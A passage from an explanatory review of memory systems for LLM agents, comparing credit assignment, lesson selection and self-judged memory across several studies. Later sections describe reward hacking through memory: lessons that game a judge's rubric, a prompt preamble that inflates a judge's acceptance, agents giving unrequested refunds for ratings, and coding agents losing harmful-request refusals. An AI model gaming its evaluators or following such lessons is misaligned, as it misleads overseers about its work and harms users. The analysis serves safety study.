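2. The system draws a random number from each distribution and retrieves the K memories with the highest draws. This is Thompson sampling. A proven memory nearly always gets a high number, but an uncertain one sometimes does too, so it gets a chance to prove itself.
3. The agent condenses the retrieved memories into a short note and attempts the task with both the note and the memories.
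4. To assign credit, the system compares the result R with the results of K further attempts, each without one of the memories. The contribution of memory i is Aᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ, where R₋ᵢ is the result without it. This is 1 if the agent succeeded only with the memory, −1 if it succeeded only without it, and 0 if the memory made no difference.
5. The system turns these results into a target for each memory and trains the estimator to predict it.

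The target is

yᵢ = w(1 + Aᵢ)/2 + (1 − w)(R + R̄ᵢ)/2

where R̄ᵢ is the average result of the further attempts that still included memory i, and w sets the balance between the memory's own contribution and the general success of runs that used it. For example, let w be 0.5 and suppose an agent succeeds with three memories and fails only when the first is missing. The first memory's target is 1 and the other two get 0.625. MemRL would have given all three the same reward.

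Training pulls the mean of each predicted distribution towards its target. It also penalises wide distributions, incorrect rankings of memories within a task, and evidence that contradicts the target. The paper calls its method "Bayesian-style", though this is ordinary model training rather than an exact application of Bayes' rule.

Xu and colleagues tested BEAM on maths, science, philosophy, coding and Humanity's Last Exam, with each task appearing once. The average score rose from 48.2% to 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48.6% to 54.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best competing memory systems reached 49.5% and 52.1%. BEAM came first in nine of the ten comparisons, although some of these gains are only a few questions. For example, the maths scores with DeepSeek are consistent with an improvement from 35 to 40 out of 60.

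MemRL scored 48.7% and 49.4% in the same tests, barely better than no memory. In its own main experiment, each task appeared ten times, so its values had time to develop. In these tests, each question appeared only once, and many had little in common. MemRL would probably suit a weekly copper brief better than exam questions.

To assign credit among three memories, BEAM needs results from four attempts at every task. This may be practical for exam questions, but a pipeline that places orders or emails customers can't safely repeat its work just to see which lesson mattered. When Xu's team replaced BEAM's method with a test of each memory on its own, scores fell on all three benchmarks they tried.

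The rewards again came from correct answers and code tests. A judge that makes random errors would add noise to the comparisons. Suppose a run fails both with and without a lesson, and the judge passes 30% of failures at random. Its two verdicts will differ 42% of the time, so the system will often credit or blame a lesson that changed nothing. These errors tend to cancel out over many runs.

A consistent bias in the judge doesn't cancel out. If confident wording makes the judge pass runs it would otherwise fail, leaving out the lesson that recommends it will lower the score, and BEAM will correctly identify that lesson as the cause. Better credit assignment therefore makes it easier to find lessons that influence the judge, even if they don't improve the work. As such results accumulate, the distribution narrows around the wrong value.

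### How many lessons should an agent get?

After ranking the lessons, the system must still choose how many to include. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number on computing questions from Humanity's Last Exam, three memories worked better than one or five. The IBM study tested much larger numbers on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps.

In the study, each model wrote one to three lessons after each practice run. It then merged two lessons only if following one was equivalent to following the other, and counted how many original lessons each merged one represented. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, reduced 290 lessons to 191, 144 of which had come up only once. The models then attempted 168 new tasks with either the full set or a smaller one. One way to choose a smaller set was to take every lesson that had come up at least three times, plus some from similar tasks.

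The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the number of lessons in brackets.

| Model | No memory | All lessons | Best set tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% (207) | the full set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | not tested | 94.6% (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% (72) | the full set |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% (191) | the full set |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% (87) | the full set |
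| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% (199) | 55.4% (about 29) |

DeepSeek's score rose as it got more lessons, from 82.7% with 12 to 83.9% with 19, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. The model had written the set of 12 as a summary when asked for a few highly relevant rules. Jayaram and colleagues thought these rules read well, but the rules produced less than a third of the gain from the full set. Many of the useful lessons were about situations that had come up only once, so a summary tends to leave them out.

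The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, also gained from its full set of lessons but did better with a selection of about 29. Gemma hardly benefited from its full set, and a small core of lessons made it perform worse. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model.

It is plausible that weak models need fewer lessons, but the evidence comes mainly from gpt-oss. It solved about seven more tasks with the selected lessons than with the full set, and the researchers treat differences of fewer than five as noise. When they repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed between success and failure, although the total number of successes hardly changed. They also compared the sets of lessons on the test tasks themselves, which favours whichever set happened to do well on those tasks.

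There is better evidence that stronger models can use a large set of lessons. The researchers repeated the experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash in CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, running each version twice. The average score rose from 87.8% without memory to 93.2% with all 164 lessons, but only to 88.4% with the 29 that had come up most often.

Another weakness of choosing lessons by frequency is that a common lesson can be wrong. Many runs had produced the advice to keep requesting pages of an app's results until one has fewer items than the page limit. An agent assumed that the limit was 20 when it was 5. It received 5 items, concluded that it had reached the last page and missed the rest. The researchers had to correct the lesson by hand.

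In this study, AppWorld's own checks determined whether each practice run had succeeded. A language-model judge would mislabel some runs, and a system that includes every lesson would pass any resulting bad advice to every later run. Selecting lessons might keep out some of that advice, but only if the ranking uses something other than the same judge's verdicts.

Selection also saves money. The full set raised DeepSeek's token use per task by 78%, while the 47 lessons that had come up at least twice raised it by 27% and achieved more than half of the full set's gain. IBM's library now retrieves a selection by default, because a weak model given too many lessons completes fewer tasks without producing an error message that would alert the developer.

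## Do agents perform better with a memory they judged themselves?

Sometimes they do. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, gave web agents a memory that relied on the agents' own verdicts, and the agents completed 5 to 8 percentage points more tasks than without it. This is the clearest evidence for self-judged memory, but there is little else like it. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that most memory systems learn whether a run succeeded from the environment, unit tests or a benchmark's labels. Results from those systems show that lessons can help when the outcome of a run is known, but not whether they still help when a judge has to work it out.

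If the judge that labelled the earlier runs also grades the final results of an experiment, a gain may only mean that the agents have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

The table below therefore lists where the memory's success signal and the final score each come from. The rest of this section covers two of the listed studies in detail. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in teams of agents, and *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents avoid mistakes they have seen before.

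| Study | Success signal for the memory | Final score | Tasks | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Benchmark | Benchmark | ALFWorld | 40% | 59% |
| Fang and colleagues (Memp) | Benchmark | Benchmark | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | 42.1% | 77.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues (MemRL) | Benchmark | Benchmark | New tasks from four benchmarks | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Benchmark | Benchmark | AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
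| Huang and colleagues (best of six systems) | Environment | Environment | ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B | 50.7 | 57.2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (ReasoningBank) | The agent's own model | Benchmark | WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Wu and colleagues (LLMA-Mem) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Team coding, Qwen3-32B | 48.0 | 49.4 |

The gain in one row is a poor guide to the gain in the next, because the tasks, models and agents differ. The scaffold, the code that runs the model and passes it tool results, can also matter as much as the memory. Jayaram and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 without any memory completed 72.0% of AppWorld tasks in the scaffold of ACE, a competing memory system, and 79.8% in their own. Anyone who compared only the final scores would have attributed this gap to the memory. Two runs of gpt-oss-120b with the same setup scored 56.0% and 54.8%, a difference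 as large as the lead over ACE that the team had first counted as a win.

### Memp: lessons from runs with known outcomes

The largest gain in the table comes from Memp's store of runs already known to be correct. Fang and colleagues found a similar gain on ALFWorld's test tasks for all three models they tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 35.0% to 74.7%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 41.3% to 77.2%. GPT-4o also took an average of 15 steps instead of 24.

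The results were less consistent on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under constraints. With the memory, GPT-4o's score for common sense rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its score for meeting hard constraints fell from 12.9 to 9.8, even though the memory held only correct runs. Claude showed the same pattern, while Qwen improved on both. Perhaps the agents learned from the stored plans what a sensible trip looks like but paid less attention to what the traveller had asked for.

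Memories chosen at random also raised GPT-4o's common-sense score from 71.9 to 74.6, slightly more than memories from similar requests did (73.4). Memories matched by keyword raised it most, to 76.0. Part of the gain may therefore come from seeing any worked plan, so a developer who sees scores rise after turning on memory can't assume that the system is choosing lessons well.

Fang's team also let the agent update its memory store during testing. One version added every trajectory, one kept only successful ones, and one rewrote a memory whenever it had led to a failure. Rewriting worked best. By the final group of tasks, it was 0.7 points ahead of the next-best version and saved 14 more steps. But it relied on the benchmark to identify which runs had failed. The team lists this dependence as a limitation and suggests that future work could use a language-model judge instead, so that the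 agent would assess its own work and build memories from it.

### ReasoningBank: lessons from the agent's own verdicts

ReasoningBank does roughly what Fang's team proposed. After each web task, the same model that acted as the agent reads the request, the trajectory, the final state of the page and the agent's reply, and decides whether the run succeeded. It then writes up to three lessons. It is instructed to explain why a successful run worked, or to reflect on the causes of a failure and suggest how to prevent them.

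Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The system adds it to the store and never merges or deletes anything. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier task and puts its lessons into the prompt. Before each action, the agent must consider whether to use each lesson.

In one shopping task, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a stored hint, it opened the full order history and found the right one.

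The agents started with an empty memory, worked through the tasks one at a time, and never learned the true results. The final scores came from the benchmarks' own checks, so a lenient judge couldn't have inflated them. WebArena tests agents on working websites, SWE-bench Verified has them fix real software bugs, and Mind2Web checks whether they choose the right action at each step of a web task.

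| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 684 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena | 684 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena | 684 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| WebArena, shopping only | 187 | Gemma 3 12B | 17.1% | 24.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |
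| Mind2Web, unfamiliar domains | 912 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, but on WebArena, memory improved the score in all 15 combinations of model and task group. It also shortened the runs, from 9.7 steps to 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Task order could still affect performance, since each lesson in memory depends on the tasks that came before it. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Ye and colleagues repeated runs of two memory-based methods and shuffled the tasks. The results varied a lot and depended on the order.

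The evidence that the lessons transfer to unfamiliar work is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues point to WebArena tasks that span several websites, where ReasoningBank beat the strongest alternative by an average of 4.6 points. There were only 29 of these tasks, so the gain was four extra successes in total across three models. On Mind2Web's unfamiliar domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right action more often (36.6% of steps, up from 31.9%), but it completed only about 15 of 912 tasks, up from 9.

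The way the system writes lessons seems to matter as well as the judge's verdicts. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% without memory. Two older designs that store only runs the judge has passed raised this to 40.6% (Synapse, which keeps whole trajectories) and 44.4% (AWM, which extracts reusable workflows). ReasoningBank reached 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. Adding failures lowered AWM's score to 42.2%, probably because it copied bad workflows from the failed runs.

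ReasoningBank needs some successful runs to learn from, though. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave it and two other systems almost only failed runs, agents using them rarely improved on new tasks. Ouyang's agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of WebArena tasks to begin with, so they had many successful runs to learn from.

### Would a better judge have helped?

The judge in these experiments wasn't very accurate. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the true result 72.7% of the time. If it was equally likely to be wrong about successes and failures, more than a quarter of the runs it passed had failed.

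Ouyang's team tested how much the judge's errors mattered by replacing its verdicts with the true labels and flipping some of them at random, to imitate judges with accuracies from 50% to 100%. Perfect labels gave the best results, but success rates were similar for judge accuracies between 70% and 90%. The team concludes that ReasoningBank is robust to judging errors.

One reason may be that a wrong verdict does limited harm in this design. It changes the instructions for writing the lesson, but the system keeps something from every run, and the model still processes the whole trajectory. Even when the judge labels a failed run a success, the model can still pick out a useful step from it. Wrong verdicts would probably do more harm in a system that kept only the runs its judge had passed.

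The simulated judge also made its errors at random, whereas real judges have consistent biases that don't average out. A 75% accurate judge with such a bias could do much more harm than one that gets a random quarter of its verdicts wrong. Ouyang's main results come from a real judge, so its biases didn't cancel out the benefit on these websites, but the simulation doesn't measure how much they reduced it.

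*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes conditions in which errors in self-evaluation do a lot of harm. Agents gave their own wrong runs inflated scores, and retrieval then brought those runs back as guidance. Regrading the runs with a stronger model, or one from another family, didn't reliably correct the stored memory. The paper doesn't dispute gains like ReasoningBank's, but treats this problem as a limit on where to expect them.

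*COUNTERMEM* (2026) directly compares ReasoningBank with a variant whose memory receives checked outcomes. The comparison can't settle the question because the paper doesn't specify which model ran the agents, and the methods also store and use memory differently. *COUNTERMEM* cautions that the result doesn't establish that verified feedback generally hurts performance. The best evidence comparing judge labels with true labels in one system is therefore still Ouyang's simulation on 187 shopping tasks.

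### Memory or more attempts?

A memory uses tokens (the units of text a model processes), which a developer could instead use to let the agent try each task several times. Ouyang and colleagues tested repeated attempts on the shopping tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash made five attempts at each task without memory, and the same model picked the best one. This raised its success rate from 39.0% to 42.2%. With ReasoningBank and a single attempt, its success rate was 49.7%.

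Memory also used far fewer tokens than five attempts without it, which would take roughly 250,000 per task. Across WebArena, an average task took about 51,000 tokens without memory and 53,000 with it, including judging and writing lessons. Shorter runs offset about 40% of the tokens those two steps used.

At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 52.4% of the tasks, but the model often picked the wrong one, so its chosen answer was right on only 42.2%. With a reliable way to recognise a success, five attempts would have slightly outperformed the memory, at about five times the cost. A programmer with a good set of tests might reasonably choose more attempts, but someone producing market briefs has no such tests, so the memory looks like the better choice. Combining memory with five attempts worked best, and the model's chosen answer was then right on 55.1% of tasks.

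Few other studies make this comparison. *COUNTERMEM* compared its own method with ReasoningBank and a version of ReasoningBank with extra attempts, giving each a budget of 6 million tokens. This is fairer than giving each the same number of attempts, but the budget excludes training, and the paper doesn't report how the tokens were divided between building the memory and solving the tasks.

*SimAuthor* (2026), a system that writes scientific simulators, shows why comparing methods by number of attempts can mislead. It carries feedback and notes from one revision to the next, which makes its prompts long. A hundred of its attempts use about 3.8 times as many tokens as a hundred independent ones, so a fair comparison would allow about 380 independent attempts. However, it uses its notes only within a single problem, which is closer to retrying than to learning across tasks.

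Zhang and colleagues ruled out a bigger token budget as the reason MemRL beat Memp on Humanity's Last Exam. MemRL used about 32,000 tokens per question, about the same as Memp. The studies of Memp, LLMA-Mem and BenchTrace don't compare memory with extra attempts.

### Does experience help a team more than extra agents?

ReasoningBank's experiments used single agents. Wu and colleagues tested teams of agents on 300 tasks in coding, research and database work. Their system, LLMA-Mem, records each task and its lessons. After every five tasks, it groups similar lessons, and when a group includes at least two successful runs, a model turns the group into a general procedure. The system also tracks what each agent is good at.

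For coding and research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores the quality of the work and of the team's communication. A run is recorded in memory as a success if the two scores average at least 60%. The study's final results come from the same scores, so the agents may have partly adapted to Claude's preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models that ran the agents, and in those runs it graded itself throughout.

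For example, one stored procedure, labeled a proven workflow, has the first agent create a working file immediately, before anyone plans or discusses the task. The system had recorded 24 successes and 22 failures for it. The agents see the success rate next to the advice, so they can at least discount the word "proven".

The overall gains were small. On the paper's main measure, memory improved results in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. But this measure is an average of running averages, which gives early tasks far more weight than late ones. In a series of 100 tasks, the first ten determine about a third of the result and the last ten less than 1%. This makes it a poor test of a memory that starts almost empty. With a plain average of the two scores, memory helped in nine combinations and hurt in three, and the mean gain works out to about 1.4 points.

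Other memory designs did worse. MARBLE, the benchmark's standard memory, scored below the no-memory baseline on the paper's main measure in seven of the 12 combinations, and A-Mem, another memory system, did so in six.

LLMA-Mem's own gain depends heavily on its settings. Wu's team varied them on the coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, where the agents scored 48.0 without memory:

| Who can read a lesson | Tasks between updates to the procedures | Score |
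|---|---|---|
| Only the agent that learned it | 5 | 49.4 |
| The whole team | 5 | 48.6 |
| Own task records, shared procedures | 5 | 46.9 |
| Only the agent that learned it | 2 | 45.1 |
| Only the agent that learned it | 10 | 46.9 |
| Only the agent that learned it | 20 | 47.3 |

Four of the six versions did worse than no memory. The main comparison used the best version, which the team chose using the same tasks, so the reported gain is probably a little too high. It makes sense that private lessons would help in coding, where a lesson about debugging may only distract the agent that plans the work. But private lessons beat shared ones by less than one point, on one model and one type of task.

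The team also varied the number of agents, using 16 research tasks and LLMA-Mem throughout.

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 |

Larger teams usually scored higher, but five Claude agents beat seven by 0.4 points, three Qwen3-32B agents beat five by 0.8, and one Qwen3-next agent beat three by 1.1. Wu and colleagues interpret such reversals as evidence that a small team can overtake a larger one by making better use of experience. However, these margins are very small for 16 tasks. The team-size results also include no teams without memory, so we can't tell whether experience contributed to the reversals. Coordination problems in the larger teams could have produced the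 same scores.

A better argument for small teams in the same data is that seven agents used five to seven times as many tokens as one, usually with little change in the quality of the work. Half of each task's score is for communication. For the quality of the work alone, one Claude agent scored 77.1 and seven scored 78.2. DeepSeek went from 72.1 to 73.3, and Qwen3-32B from 72.3 to 71.7. Only Qwen3-next improved much, from 61.0 to 75.7.

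### Do agents avoid the mistakes they have seen?

An average score can rise even if the lessons prevent none of the mistakes they describe. BenchTrace directly tests whether lessons prevent mistakes, using 1,821 recorded runs whose failures AI annotators and human experts have labelled. An agent first learns from a recorded run that contains a particular kind of failure. It may then see several more runs without that kind of failure. Finally, it takes over a run just before a failure of the same kind occurred, and the test measures how often the agent avoids that failure.

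Huang and colleagues vary how similar the two failures are. The agent may return to the run it learned from, a different run of the same subtask, or a different subtask. In Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, a different subtask is a different game. A note to walk north from the police chief's office can help when the agent returns to the same game but is useless in another. A note to examine any object a character hands over could help in both.

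The recorded runs include the environment's actual score, so the agents don't have to judge whether they succeeded, but they still have to work out what went wrong. A self-judged system would have to do both.

The next table shows how often Qwen3-32B avoided the failure in Jericho when it returned to the same run. The number of runs includes the one with the failure. ReAct is the plain agent without memory.

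| System | After 1 run | After 5 runs | After 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| RAG | 30.8% | 22.2% | 9.1% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |
| MemRL | 32.1% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| AutoSkill | 25.9% | 37.0% | 27.3% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as unrelated runs pile up, and EvoTest's fall from 48.1% to 16.7% seems to support this. But ReAct, which has no lessons to forget, also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, so the cases in the last column may have been harder. Each system probably had only about a dozen of these cases, since 36.4% matches 4 out of 11. Only ReMem, which tidies its memory store as it goes, kept its rate steady, and that result also rests on a handful of cases.

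When the agents moved to a different game after one run, all six memory systems scored lower than ReAct. ReAct made 23.9% of the possible progress, and the memory systems made between 17.6% and 23.0%. AutoSkill was the best at avoiding the mistake (an avoidance rate of 46.2%, against 26.7% for ReAct) but had the lowest score, perhaps because its agent applied the old game's lessons too rigidly.

ReAct also had the highest score on group travel planning, at 41.1%, compared with 36.5% to 40.9% for the memory systems. But across all six environments, the memory systems beat ReAct in 24 of 36 comparisons when the agents ran on Qwen3-32B. The gains could be large on some tasks, such as ALFWorld, where MemRL raised GPT-4.1's score from 49.3 to 64.8.

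BenchTrace also asked the models to explain the recorded failures. Both models noticed that something had gone wrong in about 94% of runs, but fewer than 30% of their answers identified both the right steps and the right cause. For mistakes in a single action, agents avoided the failure 48.5% of the time when the model had explained it correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. When the model had found the right steps but misunderstood the cause, the rate works out to about 21%. Some failures may be harder both to explain and to avoid, so the wrong explanations may not have caused all of this difference.

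## Can the memory teach agents to please the judge instead of doing the task?

Yes, the memory can teach agents to raise the judge's score without doing the task better, even if no agent is trying to cheat. This is called rubric gaming, and it is a form of reward hacking, the general term for exploiting flaws in how performance is measured. Benchmarks scored ReasoningBank's final runs, but a developer who has only a judge's scores may see them rise while the work stays the same or gets worse.

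### How it happens without training

Suppose the copper crew's judge slightly prefers confident forecasts. On 2 February the writer happens to write that copper "will" rise, rather than its usual "may", and the brief gets an 8 instead of a 7. A model compares this brief with earlier ones and stores a lesson to state forecasts firmly. The writer follows the lesson the next Monday and gets another 8, so the lesson moves up the ranking.

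The store also contains a lesson to leave out forecasts that the research notes don't support. Following it makes the briefs more reliable, but a judge that hasn't read the notes can't tell, so the score doesn't change. If the system ranks lessons by score, this one falls in the ranking. After a few months the writer may get mostly advice about tone, even though nobody intended that.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, describes the same process, in which agents store trajectories that got good feedback, retrieve them for similar tasks, and may turn behaviour that worked under particular evaluation conditions into a general strategy. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that selecting memories purely for task performance also tends to remove safety rules. For example, a lesson to ask permission before emailing a customer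 may never raise a score. If the system then drops it, later agents have no record of the rule.

Some simple arithmetic shows when gaming pays. As before, let p be the share of runs that succeed, r the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it passes. The share of all runs that the judge passes is

pr + (1 − p)f

A lesson can raise the pass rate by making more runs succeed (a higher p) or by making failed runs look better (a higher f). Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, and agents succeed 40% of the time. Raising either p or f by 10 percentage points then raises the pass rate by 6 points. If agents succeed only 20% of the time, raising p by 10 points still adds 6 points, but raising f by 10 points adds 8. Gaming the judge therefore raises the pass rate most on hard tasks. It may also be easier than doing the task better, since an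 agent can adopt a firm tone without doing any research.

The unintentional biases covered earlier are more dangerous than uniform generosity because they favour some kinds of output over others. A judge that is equally generous to everything doesn't teach agents to please it, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

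Wahi compares three ways to optimise for a score: training the weights, choosing the best of several outputs, and revising stored text such as prompts and memories. All three can amplify a judge's mistakes. A shortcut that an agent finds while revising one answer may affect only that answer, but storing it in a shared prompt can spread it to a whole class of later answers. People who read the stored text may not recognise a harmful lesson such as "state forecasts firmly", because it sounds like ordinary editorial advice.

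### A perfect score for no research

PraisonAI's documentation has an example in which rubric gaming would be very easy. A sample program asks an agent to research the electric vehicle market and scores the report with a short function instead of a language model. The function looks for certain words:

| Text in the report | What the code comments call it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "References:" or the number 1 in square brackets | Citations | 0.3 |
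| "according to", "study shows", "research indicates" | Multiple sources | 0.1 each |
| "however" or "on the other hand" | Balanced perspective | 0.2 |
| "conclusion" or "in summary" | Conclusion | 0.2 |

This made-up report contains no research:

Experts say the electric vehicle market is changing, and one study shows that the change will continue. Research indicates that buyers are interested, but the future is uncertain. References are available on request.

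The report gets 0.3 for the word "References:", 0.3 for the three stock phrases, 0.2 for "However" and 0.2 for "In summary", for a total of 1.0, the maximum. This score is above PraisonAI's storage threshold, so the program stores the report in long-term memory and prints a message that it has stored high-quality research.

A careful report could score 0 even though it links to sources in the text, introduces them with "the ministry reported", qualifies claims with "but", and ends on a forecast. Without one of the two reference markers, a report with all the other phrases scores at most 0.7, which is just too low for PraisonAI to store it.

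The agent doesn't have to know any of this. Suppose it writes 20 reports, and only the five that happen to contain enough of the phrases are kept in memory. If the next agent receives those five as examples of good research, it will probably pick up their phrasing, and more of its reports will pass. The sample program searches the memory for related reports but only prints how many it found, so a developer would have to add the reports to the next prompt for this to happen.

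### A real case with a language-model judge

The PraisonAI function is only a demonstration, and a language model is harder to fool than a word search. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar failure from months of running self-improving agents that reviewed contracts and code. One model rewrote an agent's prompt, and the system tested the new version and kept it if the score didn't fall. A stored prompt works much like a lesson in memory, since every later run receives it.

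In some of these tests, the agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The model rewriting the prompt added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses didn't change.

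The test sets used to score explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1% and 80.0% must come from different numbers of cases, which makes the size of the increase uncertain. The judge had also been rejecting some correct explanations because they lacked a standard phrase, so part of the increase may have come from good explanations that now passed. Even so, anyone who saw only the score would have thought the agent had become much better at its job.

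### Essays that improved only for their judge

Researchers first studied this effect within single conversations, where nothing carried over to later tasks. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays written by people. The same model acted as both author and judge. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it, five times in all. Each version then went to three human annotators with a humanities background, who scored it with the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of edits.

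With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the humans', which fell in the last round. When Pan's team had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the humans', so the gap can't just be due to GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays.

The shared conversation seems to have been the cause. The researchers showed each role, author and judge, either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the humans' scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Each version of the test used only 23 essays, though, so it could have missed a smaller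 gap.

Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which human and judge scores both kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the humans saw no further improvement after the first edit, or saw the essays get worse in the last few rounds. So gaming was most visible where the rubric was hardest to define. GPT-4 showed less gaming. It still scored the essays higher than the humans did, but the humans also thought the later essays were getting better.

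A separate 2024 paper on the side effects of feedback loops, whose first author is also called Pan, reports that when a model revised tweets to get more engagement, the tweets also became more toxic. The score did not account for toxicity, which people care about.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but Khullar and colleagues found a similar bias in newer models, and giving the judge a fresh conversation should help with both. A long-term memory could undo some of that benefit if the judge and the agents retrieve the same lessons, because they would again share a history. Every's writing tool Spiral has a similar setup, with a grader that draws on memory. Pan's experiments didn't test shared long-term memory, so this risk is only an inference from them.

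### When refunds earn good ratings

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a memory can lead agents to chase good feedback in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied "misevolution", their term for self-improvement that goes wrong, in the model's weights, the agent's memory, the tools it creates and its workflow.

The first memory test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case listed past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassuring the patient and suggesting deep breathing had worked well before. The new patient had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again offered reassurance and breathing exercises. In a customer-service case, an agent learned that refunds led to good ratings and offered one that nobody had asked for.

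The test covered seven models, and both a language model and a person judged the responses. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. None of the models did so without the memory.

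The difference between zero and over 60% is convincing evidence that the memory caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so we can't tell from this result how often an agent's own memory would become this misleading.

A second test let the memory develop by itself. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings.

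So a single bad lesson may be enough to cause a sudden change, which a developer who looks only for a slow decline could miss. But the evidence for the sudden change comes from one 100-round simulation in which each test request counted for ten percentage points.

Shao's team also found that agents can lose safe behaviour even when nothing in the memory rewards unsafe behaviour. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and record strategies for fixing software. Then they asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. By the benchmark's measure, the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

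This isn't rubric gaming, because the agent gained no points by writing harmful code. Shao and colleagues think both problems arise because agents rely on past experience without checking whether it fits the new situation. That is plausible, since a list of successful fixes might encourage a model to treat every request as a problem to solve. But the comparison was between the strategies and no memory, so it can't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of simply having a lot of coding advice in the prompt.

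*MemEvoBench* (2026), a later benchmark for the safety of agent memories, supports the same conclusion. Unsafe responses dropped substantially when the researchers removed a memory that represented the result of earlier misevolution. The pattern was similar with A-Mem, a more realistic memory system, and models remained vulnerable to biased user feedback.

### Can a warning or a better rubric stop it?

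The simplest remedy Shao's team tried was telling agents to treat retrieved memories only as reference and make their own decisions. With this warning, the average rate of unsafe choices in the handwritten cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The warning is worth including because it is easy to add, but agents still followed the bad example about half the time.

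Developers can also try to improve the judge. Wahi tried over six rounds to bring a code-quality judge closer to reference scores for 54 code repositories. Stricter definitions and extra rules left exact agreement between 43% and 46%, no better than at the start. Agreement rose to 52% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, a gain of only three repositories over the original judge. Another model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Asking for reasons first is an easy change, but the judge still makes many errors that a memory could store.

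### ANCHOR: a supervisor outside the loop

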